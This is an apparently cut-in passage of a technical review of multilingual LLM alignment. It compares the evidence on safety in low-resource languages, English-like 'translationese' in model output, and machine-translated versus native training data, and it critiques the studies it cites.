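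The measure of fertility is also doubtful. Shah and colleagues counted words by the spaces between them, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't always put spaces between words, so a whole phrase can count as one word. This inflates the measured fertility of three of the five zero-shot languages. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have the same problem in the high-resource group, so it is hard to say whether the error raises or lowers the overall correlation.

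The high rates may simply reflect models failing to read the language rather than siding with the user. A model that understood neither reply would pick the agreeing one about half the time, and four of the six zero-shot averages lie between 45% and 57%. Rates above 70% on some dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao are harder to explain by guessing, although one of the two fixed replies may just have been the more probable text. The study did not test the models before alignment, so it can't separate these possibilities.

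### Is the bottleneck in pretraining or in alignment data?

Lucas and colleagues argue that the main problem is pretraining. A model that has seen little Hausa can't judge answers in Hausa, and later alignment can't make up for that. General skill in a language does rise with the amount of text. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better on average in English than in African languages, and that scores were higher in Zulu and Hausa than in Wolof, which has less data.

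The argument relies heavily on work by Shen and colleagues. They balanced their alignment data across languages, but it still helped low-resource languages much less. SFT on a single low-resource language did not help even in that language. This suggests that the amount of alignment data was not the problem, though the quality of the machine translation could have been.

Their direct test of pretraining was less convincing. They applied the same SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

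Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless, on 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and averaged 67.1% in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the gap to 0.2 points at most. In six dialects, the classifiers still missed more harmful text, by about 6 points. Lucas and colleagues treat this remaining gap as proof of a pretraining bottleneck, but they also attribute it to the alignment objective. Fine-tuning repaired nearly all of the original gap, which is better evidence against such a bottleneck.

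To their credit, Lucas and colleagues list results that would refute their claims. One is that a reward model trained only on high-resource data does equally well on the low-resource tiers of M-RewardBench. But M-RewardBench has no low-resource tier, so nobody can run that test as written. They also credit Dang and colleagues with finding a gain of only 2.4% from multilingual RLHF in low-resource languages. That figure comes from Shen and colleagues. Dang and colleagues found clear gains in languages they had left out of training.

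The position paper's preferred remedy, safety context distillation, reportedly cuts harmful output by 78–89%. The paper classes it as a pretraining method, but context distillation usually means fine-tuning a model on answers it gave while its prompt contained extra instructions. If that is the method used here, its success would count in favor of alignment data.

Better alignment data seems to work where a model already knows the language reasonably well. *mR3* attributes its gains to multilingual training examples, and refusals in Slovenian and Slovak helped the 70B model in the RefusEU experiment. Verma and Bharadwaj also call for fine-tuning in each language.

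Ghosal and colleagues improved the accuracy of reward models in languages with much less text without changing the models' weights. Before each answer to be scored, they placed examples of good and bad answers in related languages such as Hindi. A separate retrieval model, trained partly on labeled examples in the low-resource language, chose the examples. Accuracy rose by 12.8% in Bodo and, with a larger reward model, by 24.2% in Santali. The reward models had no new pretraining, so they must already have had some relevant knowledge that they were not using. Pretraining probably sets a limit in such languages, but these reward models had not reached it.

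## Do aligned models write other languages as if translating from English?

To some extent, they do. Models that write grammatical Swedish or Chinese still use words, sentence structures and levels of formality that suit English better, even when they aren't translating an English text. Several teams have measured this, but most tested only finished assistants and didn't compare them with models before alignment.

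### What unnatural output looks like

Phrasing that sounds translated is easy to notice in everyday dialogue, which depends heavily on tone. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) collects 600 English subtitle lines with Swedish translations by GPT-5 and by OPUS-MT, a smaller specialized translation program. A native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version of each line.

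| English line | Literal Swedish | More idiomatic Swedish | Problem with the literal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simone, your gift | Simone, din gåva | Simone, din present | *Gåva* is too formal for a casual moment |
| Poor little thing | Stackars lilla sak | Din stackare | *Sak* means an object, so it can sound rude when addressed to a person |
| Why don't you go get some sleep? | Varför går du inte och sover lite? | Ska inte du gå och försöka sova lite? | A caring suggestion becomes a real question |
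| It's got good bones (of a house) | Den har bra ben | Den har bra stomme | The idiom loses its meaning |

Sentence structure can carry over too. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Chinese story about a contest, in which Llama 3.1 wrote 胜利者被宣布出来 ("the winner was announced"). The grammar is correct, but Chinese uses the passive far less than English, and here it sounds too formal.

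An answer can also break local rules of politeness without containing any odd phrases. Under the Persian etiquette called taarof, for example, people may refuse an offer that they mean to accept. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), leading models score over 40% below native speakers in situations that call for taarof, and fall back on Western-style directness. A fluency score would miss this, so it is useful that *MENLO* (2025), a collection of human ratings in 47 languages, has a separate score for "localized tone", which covers local expressions and cultural sensitivity.

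### Measuring the accent

Guo and colleagues made the first systematic measurement outside translation. They asked six instruction-tuned models to describe 3,722 popular Wikipedia topics in English, French and Chinese, and compared the results with each language's own Wikipedia. They compared whole collections of text because overuse of a construction, such as a passive in every paragraph, can't be detected from a single sentence.

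Their lexical measure compares how often people and models use each word. If P is the distribution of words in the human text and Q the distribution in the model's text, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

For syntax, a program turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the words it depends on. Each word starts with its part of speech as a label. In each of two rounds, the label expands to include the labels of neighboring words, so "verb" might become "verb linked to a pronoun and an auxiliary". The similarity of two trees is the number of matching labels:

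K(T₁, T₂) = Σ_h Σ_(v₁,v₂) δ(ℓ_h(v₁), ℓ_h(v₂))

Here ℓ_h(v) is the label of word v after round h, and δ is 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't. The final score, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarity within the two groups of sentences with similarity between them:

MMD² = mean K(human, human) + mean K(model, model) − 2 × mean K(human, model)

The table gives lexical divergence, then syntactic divergence, as percentages. The first row compares human texts with other human texts, which shows how much to expect native writers to differ from each other.

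| Writer | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 23.1 / 3.5 | 24.3 / 3.2 | 25.9 / 2.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.4 / 22.2 | 38.4 / 24.2 | 41.0 / 23.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 / 13.7 | 31.2 / 12.1 | 37.1 / 20.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 23.3 / 13.6 | 28.7 / 12.7 | 39.0 / 17.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.1 / 14.8 | 31.3 / 14.7 | 34.8 / 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0 / 17.7 | 32.2 / 17.9 | 36.9 / 15.5 |
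| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 / 16.8 | 31.5 / 11.3 | 33.3 / 10.3 |

On average, the models' lexical divergence was above the human figure by 3.6 points in English, 8.0 in French and 11.1 in Chinese. Their vocabulary was therefore less natural outside English, especially in Chinese, the least similar to English. The syntactic scores cannot be compared across languages because the grammar scheme describes some languages in more detail than others. They show that models build sentences differently from people, even in English, but they do not show that the influence of English causes the difference.

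Specific grammatical patterns are better evidence of English influence. In samples of 40,000 word sequences, the pattern of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "he was named", appeared 175 times in human English, 10 times in human Chinese and 56 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Two adjectives joined by "and" appeared 37, 4 and 22 times respectively. Guo and colleagues chose these patterns because they showed the effect, so the counts are examples of English influence and don't measure its overall size.

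The team then used preference tuning to reduce the accent, but only in Chinese, because they couldn't find enough answers originally written in the other languages. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the original Chinese text and the rejected one was the same text after a model had translated it into English and back. The team discarded pairs whose two versions were almost identical or too different, then used DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on essays or on answers to questions.

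The method mostly changed syntax. When the rejected answers used in training came from Llama, syntactic divergence in answers to questions fell from 12.2 to 9.4 for Llama and from 12.3 to 10.8 for Qwen. Lexical divergence never changed by more than 5%, which is about how much the team's measures varied at random. The training did no visible harm to scores on a Chinese knowledge test, which rose by up to 0.4 points. It is less clear whether readers would notice the improvement. The team tried to collect human ratings, but annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts.

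### What native readers notice

In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell human translations from texts that people had originally written in the language, then applied them to text from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The German classifier was over 99% accurate on human text. It labeled 60% of Gemini's German and 38% of Llama's as translated, though neither model had translated anything. The Spanish figures were 57% and 35%.

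A German reader labeled none of Gemini's sentences as translated, while a Spanish reader labeled 29% of each model's sentences that way. These figures are rough because the readers were members of the research team and judged only 60 sentences per language, including human-written and translated ones. Still, they suggest that people rarely notice some of the patterns that make the models' writing resemble translation. The models mostly avoided words typical of translated German, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), but their use of the common word *auch* ("also") was closer to that in translations. Valentini and colleagues suggest that preference tuning removes the oddities people notice and leaves the rest.

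Surprisingly, both models produced less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, possibly because their training data contained more translated German and Spanish. If so, more training text in a language does not guarantee more natural writing.

### Why a model can be a poor judge of naturalness

Kunz and colleagues used their Swedish sentences to test 16 models, the base and finished versions of eight. For each sentence, they compared the average log probability per token that a model gave to the human version and to OPUS-MT's machine translation. They had chosen sentences where the machine translation sounded unnatural, so a model that is good at Swedish should usually score the human version higher.

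Given only the Swedish, nine of the 16 models favored the OPUS-MT version more often than the human one. The finished version of Gemma 3 12B did best, favoring the human version 58% of the time. When the English line was added to the prompt, all 16 models favored the machine translation. Including earlier lines of dialogue helped, but only two models ever favored the human version more than half the time.

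The models also mostly favored GPT-5's translations over the human ones. This is less worrying, because the annotators considered GPT-5's translation as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%.

A developer who used such a model's probabilities to choose training examples would tend to keep literal Swedish and discard idiomatic Swedish. Idiomatic language is often harder to predict than plain language, so a low probability does not make it wrong. RefusEU instead asked a model for a fluency score, but that model may still mistake familiar phrasing for natural phrasing.

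Probability may be a better guide to unnatural writing in languages the model knows well. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had expert translators mark unnatural passages in machine translations into Chinese and English. Llama 3.1 8B tended to give lower probability to translations in which the experts marked more passages. The team could therefore improve a translation model by removing the least probable examples from its training data. The Swedish results suggest that the same filter could do harm in a language the model knows less well.

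### Whose conventions count as a good answer

Preference data records what a particular group of people approves of, so it can favor English speakers' conventions as well as English phrasing. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's annotators as mostly crowd workers from white ethnic backgrounds. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that outsiders know little about the annotators for most reward-model datasets.

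More varied annotators may not be enough if they must choose one winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions on local topics. Three people judged the three answers to each question and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers won majority approval, so choosing a single winner would discard the others. For example, one person might reasonably date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

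The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The result shows that picking a single winner leaves out other acceptable answers, but it doesn't show that those answers reflect different cultures.

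The evidence of American conventions in models' answers is clearer. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on mental-health ethics using 392 principles from Australian psychology and psychiatry guidelines. Its 2,612 open-ended questions came with an instruction to answer in the context of Australia. Nearly all the models still mentioned American institutions or services in some answers, while the team found no similar references to Chinese or European ones. One answer gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which could delay help for an Australian in crisis.

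The team attributes this to pretraining data, which is plausible because so much English text online is American. But their experiment can't rule out alignment as a cause. They use "base model" to mean a general model before training on mental health, and at least one of these, Llama 2 13B Chat, had already been aligned.

### How much comes from alignment

English-heavy pretraining alone could make a model's writing in other languages read like a translation from English. Valentini and colleagues cite *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) as evidence that models process other languages partly through English representations, especially when their pretraining was less diverse. But the share of English can't be the whole explanation. Qwen1.5, whose Chinese developer presumably used plenty of Chinese text, wrote the least naturally of the models in all three languages that Guo and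 colleagues tested. They suspect that synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining data is the cause.

Alignment data can add to the problem. Li and colleagues had translators inspect 500 examples from a dataset used to train translation models. In 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones, more than a fifth of the text sounded unnatural. When GPT-4 polished the dataset before training, the resulting Llama model translated more naturally, and expert translators preferred its translations. When GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share with substantial translationese fell from 43% to 25%, so it could produce more natural text than it did when first translating.

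*Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) provides the most direct before-and-after test. It uses sentence pairs from a Swedish book on translationese, filtered so that both versions are the same length and one is clearly more idiomatic. AI Sweden trained Llama 3 8B further on Scandinavian text, then tuned it to follow instructions using English data that GPT-3.5 had translated into Swedish. That tuning cut the share of pairs in which the model favored the idiomatic version from 82% to 60%. Accuracy on established idioms fell from 94% to 89%, while most grammar scores fell by less than a point. In smaller models that Kunz trained, the losses appeared early in tuning, so using less translated data might not have prevented them.

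Kunz and colleagues later tested more models on the book pairs and the new subtitle pairs. The table shows how often each model favored the idiomatic version over the translationese one, before and after its developer's instruction tuning.

| Model | Book, before | Book, after | Subtitles, before | Subtitles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.7% | 59.0% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| AI Sweden Llama 8B | 81.3% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 52.8% |
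| EuroLLM 1.7B | 58.1% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 49.2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 61.3% | 65.4% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 56.3% | 49.3% | 47.3% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.4% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.9% | 56.3% | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.1% | 59.9% | 55.3% | 58.3% |

The extra Scandinavian pretraining had improved AI Sweden's model on both sets. Tuning removed almost all of that improvement on the book pairs and a little under half of it on the subtitles. All four Gemma models did worse on the book pairs after tuning, but three did slightly better on the subtitles. The book pairs are the fairer test because the two versions are the same length, but there are only 100 or so pairs, so changes of a few points could be chance. I would take the Gemma losses of 11 or 12 points seriously, but the Llama 3 and EuroLLM results show that instruction tuning doesn't always make a model's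 Swedish preferences less idiomatic.

There is less evidence about cultural conventions before and after alignment. According to Chua and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues found that models answer from an English-speaking cultural perspective even in other languages, and that this tendency can grow after RLHF-style training.

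## Is machine-translated training data good enough, or must native speakers write it?

Machine-translated data is good enough to teach a model to follow instructions in a new language, and models trained on it do well on many benchmarks. But the translated data also seems to make their writing less natural. Native speakers may not have to write thousands of answers to prevent this, because a model trained on enough native text can learn from its own answers instead.

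### What each kind of data costs

The cheapest option is to machine-translate a whole English dataset. Developers can also translate only the prompts and have a model write the answers. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), for example, translated 3,000 English prompts with Google Translate. In on-policy training, the model being trained writes the answers itself and learns from them using a judge's scores.

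| Source of data | Human work | Errors it can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| Translated prompts and answers | Very little | Mistranslations, translationese, topics chosen for English speakers |
| Translated prompts only | Very little | Odd prompts, English speakers' topics, faults of the model that writes the answers |
| Edited translations | Bilingual editors check every answer | English speakers' topics, literal phrasing that editors leave in |
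| Native writing | Native speakers write everything | Few examples, uneven quality |
| On-policy training | None beyond the prompts | The judge's mistakes, weaknesses the model already has |

For the Swedish experiments described in the previous section, Kunz translated 456,780 conversations in the equivalent of 144 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Native speakers take far longer to write training data. Volunteers around the world spent a year on the Aya dataset, which has 3,854 training examples in Spanish and only 423 in Russian, according to *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

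Some training examples stop being useful when translated. An exercise in correcting English grammar makes no sense in Chinese, and Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* that ordinary translation programs often struggle with prompts that mix text and code. Smaller errors are harder to catch. In the subtitle data that Kunz and colleagues collected, a literal Swedish version of "get well soon" sounds more like an order than a kind wish.

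### The Norwegian experiment

The best evidence on fluency comes from Norwegian. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model writes better Norwegian if it never trains on translated answers. The study compared three models derived from Mistral Nemo, a multilingual 12-billion-parameter model.

Two of the three started from NorMistral, a version of Mistral Nemo with further pretraining on Norwegian. The team first trained NorMistral briefly on 1,000 English conversations so that it would respond to prompts. They then used Tower+, a large translation model, to translate No Robots, a collection of human-written English prompts and answers.

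One model was trained with SFT on the translated prompts and answers. The other was trained on-policy, using only the translated prompts. At each step it generated eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo scored every answer from 1 to 10, using the original English answer as a guide. The scoring instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length. They did not explicitly target fluency, but they capped English answers to Norwegian questions at 2 points.

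The team turned each score r into an advantage A by comparing it with the scores of all eight answers to the same prompt:

A = (r − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

If the eight scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, an answer that scores 8 has an advantage of 1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, subject to the usual KL penalty.

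The third model was the instruction-tuned Mistral Nemo itself, the judge in the on-policy training.

Five native speakers, all master's students, compared the models' answers to 100 prompts that other Norwegians had written. Each prompt produced three pairs of answers, one for each pair of models, or 300 in all. The annotators chose the more fluent answer or called a tie, ignoring accuracy and completeness. Each spent 15 to 20 hours on the task at 236 kroner an hour, so the judging cost roughly 18,000 to 24,000 kroner.

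The on-policy model won 67.5% of its comparisons with the translated-SFT model, with each tie counting as half a win. Against Mistral Nemo, the on-policy model won 91.8% and the translated-SFT model won 87.5%.

Only 100 of the 300 pairs compare on-policy training with translated SFT, and about a third of those were ties. With ties counted as half a win, the 67.5% corresponds to about 51 wins, 16 losses and 33 ties. The gap between wins and losses is too lopsided to be chance, but the difference in quality was small. Samuel and colleagues describe both models as very fluent, with occasional traces of translationese in the translated-SFT answers.

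Mistral Nemo's low score is weaker evidence about alignment. Unlike the other two models, it had no extra Norwegian pretraining, and its developer has not published how it trained the instruction-tuned version. Either the lack of extra pretraining or the instruction tuning could explain its poor Norwegian.

The experiment also included no model trained on answers written by Norwegians. On-policy training produced more fluent Norwegian than training on translated answers did, but training on native speakers' answers might have worked just as well.

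### What made the Norwegian less fluent

To test more variations without more annotators, Samuel and colleagues trained a program to score fluency. When annotators preferred one answer, the program's scores matched their preference 85.5% of the time. The on-policy model scored 92.2%, the translated-SFT model 85.7% and Mistral Nemo 65.3%. The program's training data included, as examples of bad writing, Norwegian sentences that other programs had translated into English and back. It is therefore good at detecting translationese, but a gap of a few points may matter little to readers.

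The judge's fluency had almost no effect on the trained model's fluency. The team repeated the on-policy training with eight judges, whose fluency scores ranged from 39.0% to 84.2%. The trained models all scored between 92.1% and 94.2%, and the correlation between judge and model fluency was 0.067. Eight judges are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the narrow range of model scores is convincing evidence that the judge's fluency mattered little. The model trained only on Norwegian it had generated itself, so the judge's phrasing never entered the training data.

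A judge still needs to understand the language. All eight judges answered at least 86% of questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test. In languages such as Hausa and Kamba, where Shen and colleagues' reward model did no better than chance, the same method could keep a model fluent while teaching it very little.

For translated SFT, the choice of translator mattered a great deal:

| Translator | Parameters | Fluency of the trained model |
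|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2% |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4% |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | 75.5% |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4% |
| Tower+ | 72.7 billion | 85.7% |

Better translation may therefore close much of the gap, though even Tower+ left the model less fluent than on-policy training did.

A small amount of translated text also lowered the fluency score. When the team translated the 1,000 English conversations used before on-policy training, the final score fell from 94.2% to 91.0%. Four passes through the English originals lowered it only to 92.8%. These differences are not much larger than those between judges, so the claim that any exposure to translated answers is harmful needs more tests.

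### Different results in Swedish and Basque

Kunz's results support the same conclusion as the Norwegian ones. The translator, a Gemma model, was told to write natural Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. Even so, one small model that Kunz had adapted from English fell from 69% to 50% on the book pairs, no better than guessing, and from 82% to 68% on idioms.

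But Kunz did not tune any model on instructions originally written in Swedish, so the loss could come from instruction tuning itself. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar loss, though it is unclear how much translated text they were tuned on. The Norwegian experiment has a better control because its two main models shared a starting point and a set of prompts.

Basque speakers noticed no such harm. Sainz and colleagues trained 17 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of ordinary Basque text, English instructions and machine-translated Basque instructions. About 1,680 volunteers then wrote prompts and compared the models' answers, rating content and language quality separately, for a total of 12,890 judgments. The table shows the results for versions that started from Meta's instruction-tuned model. The ratings work like chess ratings, with a margin of error of 8 to 15 points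 for the three trained versions.

| Added training | Basque benchmarks | Content rating | Language rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 766 | 783 |
| Basque text and English instructions | 62.3% | 1031 | 1036 |
| Basque text and translated instructions | 61.5% | 1045 | 1034 |
| Basque text and both sets of instructions | 62.4% | 1047 | 1038 |

The language ratings of the three trained versions are practically equal, so translated instructions neither improved nor damaged the Basque. The training as a whole raised the language rating by about 250 points. Most of that gain presumably came from the ordinary Basque text, which was the most important ingredient across the study. A 70-billion-parameter version trained on Basque text and only English instructions matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, on language quality.

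The training method may explain the contrast with Norwegian. Sainz and colleagues trained the model on ordinary Basque text and translated instructions at the same time, so it continued to learn from natural Basque. The raters' tasks also differed. The Norwegian annotators had guidelines that listed typical signs of translationese, and they compared two models with few other faults. Basque output from an 8-billion-parameter model probably contains enough plain mistakes to hide the subtler ones. As in the other two studies, no model was trained on instructions written by native speakers.

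### Is translation itself the problem?

Chen and colleagues compared native with translated training data, though they measured knowledge and answer quality, not naturalness. They tuned eight base models on native Aya examples in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, and separately on the same number of English Aya examples translated into that language. They used Google Translate and Cohere's Command R for the translations.

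On a knowledge test written in Chinese, Qwen1.5 7B scored 72.3% after tuning on native data and about 68% after tuning on either translation. Neither kind of data was consistently better on translated tests of math and general knowledge. The gap was larger when models had to extract answers from a passage, where Llama 2 7B gave an exact match 30% of the time with native data and 21% with translated data.

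Results for longer answers were inconsistent. When GPT-4 Turbo graded answers to translated questions, Gemma 7B scored 216 out of 250 with native training data and 150 to 157 with translated data. Native data's advantage mostly disappeared when Command R+ was the grader or when the questions were written natively. Automated grading can't establish whether translated data is good enough if the results depend this much on the grader.

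Native examples differ from translated ones in topic as well as wording. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues translated native Chinese examples into English and back, which kept the topics but added translation errors. Models trained on this data outscored models trained on translated English data in all ten comparisons on the Chinese knowledge test, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. In Russian, the models trained on native topics were ahead in only six of ten comparisons. For knowledge, then, the topics of the examples seem to matter more than the quality of the translation.

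Even the gap in knowledge may depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When the team cut it to a hundredth of its original value, Qwen1.5 7B scored about 72% on the Chinese test with each of the three datasets.

*CroCo* found much larger losses from translated data. It translated 20,000 English examples into six European languages and used SFT to train EuroLLM-9B on all seven languages together. The model's average score on a set of language and knowledge tests fell by 3.8 to 9.9 points, depending on the language. Training the same model with DPO on pairs of its own answers to translated prompts lowered the score by at most 1.3 points in any language.

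SFT used a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO did, so that result is weaker evidence against translated answers than it looks. A smaller Aya model also lost 3 to 11 points after SFT on the best of its own answers, about as much as it lost with translated ones, so SFT itself seems to have caused most of that model's loss.

A better test is to train EuroLLM with SFT on either the English examples or their translations. The translations did more harm in five of the six languages. In Danish, for example, scores fell by 5.3 points with translated data and 1.2 with English. Translation errors are a likely reason, although training in Danish may also disturb the model's Danish more than training in English does.

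The researchers also conclude that it matters whether the model wrote the answers itself, but the evidence for this is thin. In the multilingual DPO runs, EuroLLM gained an average of 0.4 points when trained on its own answers and 0.2 when trained on answers from the smaller Aya model. None of these tests used human ratings of fluency, so they can't confirm the Norwegian result.

### Preference data

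Translation also supplies most preference data outside English. The Okapi dataset covers 26 languages, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) puts its size at 42,000 comparisons per language, or about 1.1 million in total. The practice continues in *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which translated 150,000 English preference examples into Hebrew and trained a Hebrew model on an equal mix of the two languages.

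Datasets built by native speakers are much smaller than translated ones. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 522 Indonesian prompts from native speakers, who wrote many from scratch and adapted others from teaching materials and articles. Two groups of native speakers rated five answers to each prompt for relevance and fluency and picked a favorite, which yielded 4,099 preference pairs.

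Wiyono and colleagues call the dataset fully human-authored, but language models wrote all the answers. If all five answers to a prompt sound translated, the preferred answer will too. So far the team has used the data to test language models as judges, not to train a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the native speakers on 74% of pairs and GPT-4.1 on 70%. Most judges did worst on translation tasks, where GPT-4.1 agreed only 55% of the time.

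Editing machine translations offers a compromise, since each correction produces a preference pair in which the editor's version is preferred to the machine's. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) built 800 training pairs this way, 100 for each of eight languages. In one pair, the program had left the English word "turncoat" in a German sentence, and the editor replaced it with *Verräter*.

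Such pairs can teach a model to avoid literal phrasing, but only where the editor changed something. In one of the paper's examples, the preferred and rejected German sentences are identical, so the pair teaches nothing. Every prompt is also a translation request, which limits what a model can learn about giving good advice or writing a good story in Turkish.

CAPO is also a training method, a variant of DPO that accounts for the ratio between the two answers' log probabilities. On average, models trained with it ranked the edited translation above the raw one 16% more often than models trained with DPO did. Both methods used the same data, so this doesn't show whether edited translations are better training material than raw ones. Commercial-scale training already uses professional translators' corrections, though. *Tower+* (2025), the translation model in the Norwegian experiment, was trained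 with them as preferred answers.

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on translated preference pairs and an otherwise identical model on native pairs. Guo and colleagues came close in Chinese, but each of their pairs contained one native text and one translated text. Sainz and colleagues did not train on their 12,890 Basque judgments but have released them, which could make such a test possible.

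Translated preference pairs might do less harm than translated SFT data. If both answers in a pair sound translated, training the model to prefer one should do little to teach it the style they share. *CroCo* argues similarly that a comparison remains useful when translation adds noise to both answers. But its DPO experiments translated only the prompts, so they don't test this idea.

### The case for translation

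Translation gives developers coverage that native writing can't currently match. The translated dataset Okapi has the same tasks in the same quantities for 26 languages, while the Aya volunteers produced nine times as many Spanish examples as Russian ones. Repeating the Indonesian project in 26 languages would yield roughly a tenth as many comparisons as Okapi and require two groups of native annotators for each language.

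Much of the loss also doesn't show up on standard benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage on translated math and knowledge tests, and the Basque models trained on translated instructions scored within a point of those trained on English ones. These results support using translation to train a model that answers exam questions, but they are a poor argument for it when the aim is natural writing, which those benchmarks barely measure.

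On-policy training doesn't remove the need for translation either. The Norwegian and *CroCo* experiments relied on translated prompts, which reflect English speakers' topics and assumptions. Given the results in Chinese, native speakers may help more by writing prompts about local subjects than by writing answers.

The method also requires a model that can already write the language well. Norwegian has about 5 million speakers and enough text to train NorMistral, and the Basque models had 3.5 billion tokens of Basque. A model trained on very little Kamba has no fluency to preserve, and its own answers would be poor training material. In such languages, developers need native text before on-policy training can help. Until then, translation may be the only affordable way to teach a model to follow instructions.

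## How can alignment preserve skill in many languages?

Developers can mix ordinary tasks into safety data, discard training examples that have conflicting effects across languages, or use a model's English answers to guide its answers in other languages. Most of these methods make a model more helpful without lowering its scores on knowledge tests. Whether they preserve writing quality is much less clear, because hardly any of the studies measured it.

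### Mixing safety data with ordinary tasks

The RefusEU models were trained on refusals alone, and they became worse at following the instructions in harmless prompts. The obvious remedy is to include ordinary prompts with helpful answers in the training data. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* on an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic.

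Native speakers wrote harmful prompts in each language, and Cohere's larger model Command R+ reworded a sample of them to make more. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. For the ordinary examples, the team translated English prompts and their preferred answers, then had Command R+ write a second answer directly in the target language. GPT-4 preferred Command R+'s answer to the translated one 64% to 80% of the time in four of the languages, but only 43% in Hindi.

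The main mix was 15% safety data and 85% ordinary data. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers, how often GPT-4 preferred its ordinary answers to the starting model's, and its translation scores on a variant of BLEU.

| Training | Harmful answers | Win rate | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | – | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| SFT | 13.6% | 67.4% | 29.5 | 32.5 |
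| DPO alone | 22.4% | 48.0% | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% | 25.7 | 29.5 |

Aakanksha and colleagues favor SFT followed by DPO, which gave the best ordinary answers and cut harm by more than half. But it lowered translation scores by about a fifth in both directions, far more than the half-point differences in the Zephyr models. The researchers attribute the drop to the lack of translation tasks in the training data. Alternatively, the tuned model may surround its translations with comments, which would lower the overlap with a human translation even if the translation were just as good. The scores fit either explanation. They also come from a single data mix, so they don't show how the loss changes with the share of safety data.

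With model merging, a developer doesn't have to fix the mix of training data in advance. The developer could train one copy of a model on refusals and another on ordinary tasks, or one copy per language, and then average the copies' weights. Lin and colleagues' good results with merging are weak evidence that it would preserve a model's skill in Hindi, because their models translated only into English.

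### Removing examples that conflict

When a model trains on several languages at once, an example that improves its Spanish may worsen its Korean. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such conflicts in the gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and the average Spanish example pushed them by (2, 1) and the average Korean example by (−1, 1). The dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. Because it is negative, a step that helps one language sets the other back. CONGRAD removes from each push the part that opposes the other:

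Spanish: (2, 1) − (−1/2) × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

Korean: (−1, 1) − (−1/5) × (2, 1) = (−0.6, 1.2)

The 2 and the 5 are the squared lengths of the original Korean and Spanish pushes. Adding the two results gives a shared direction of (0.9, 2.7).

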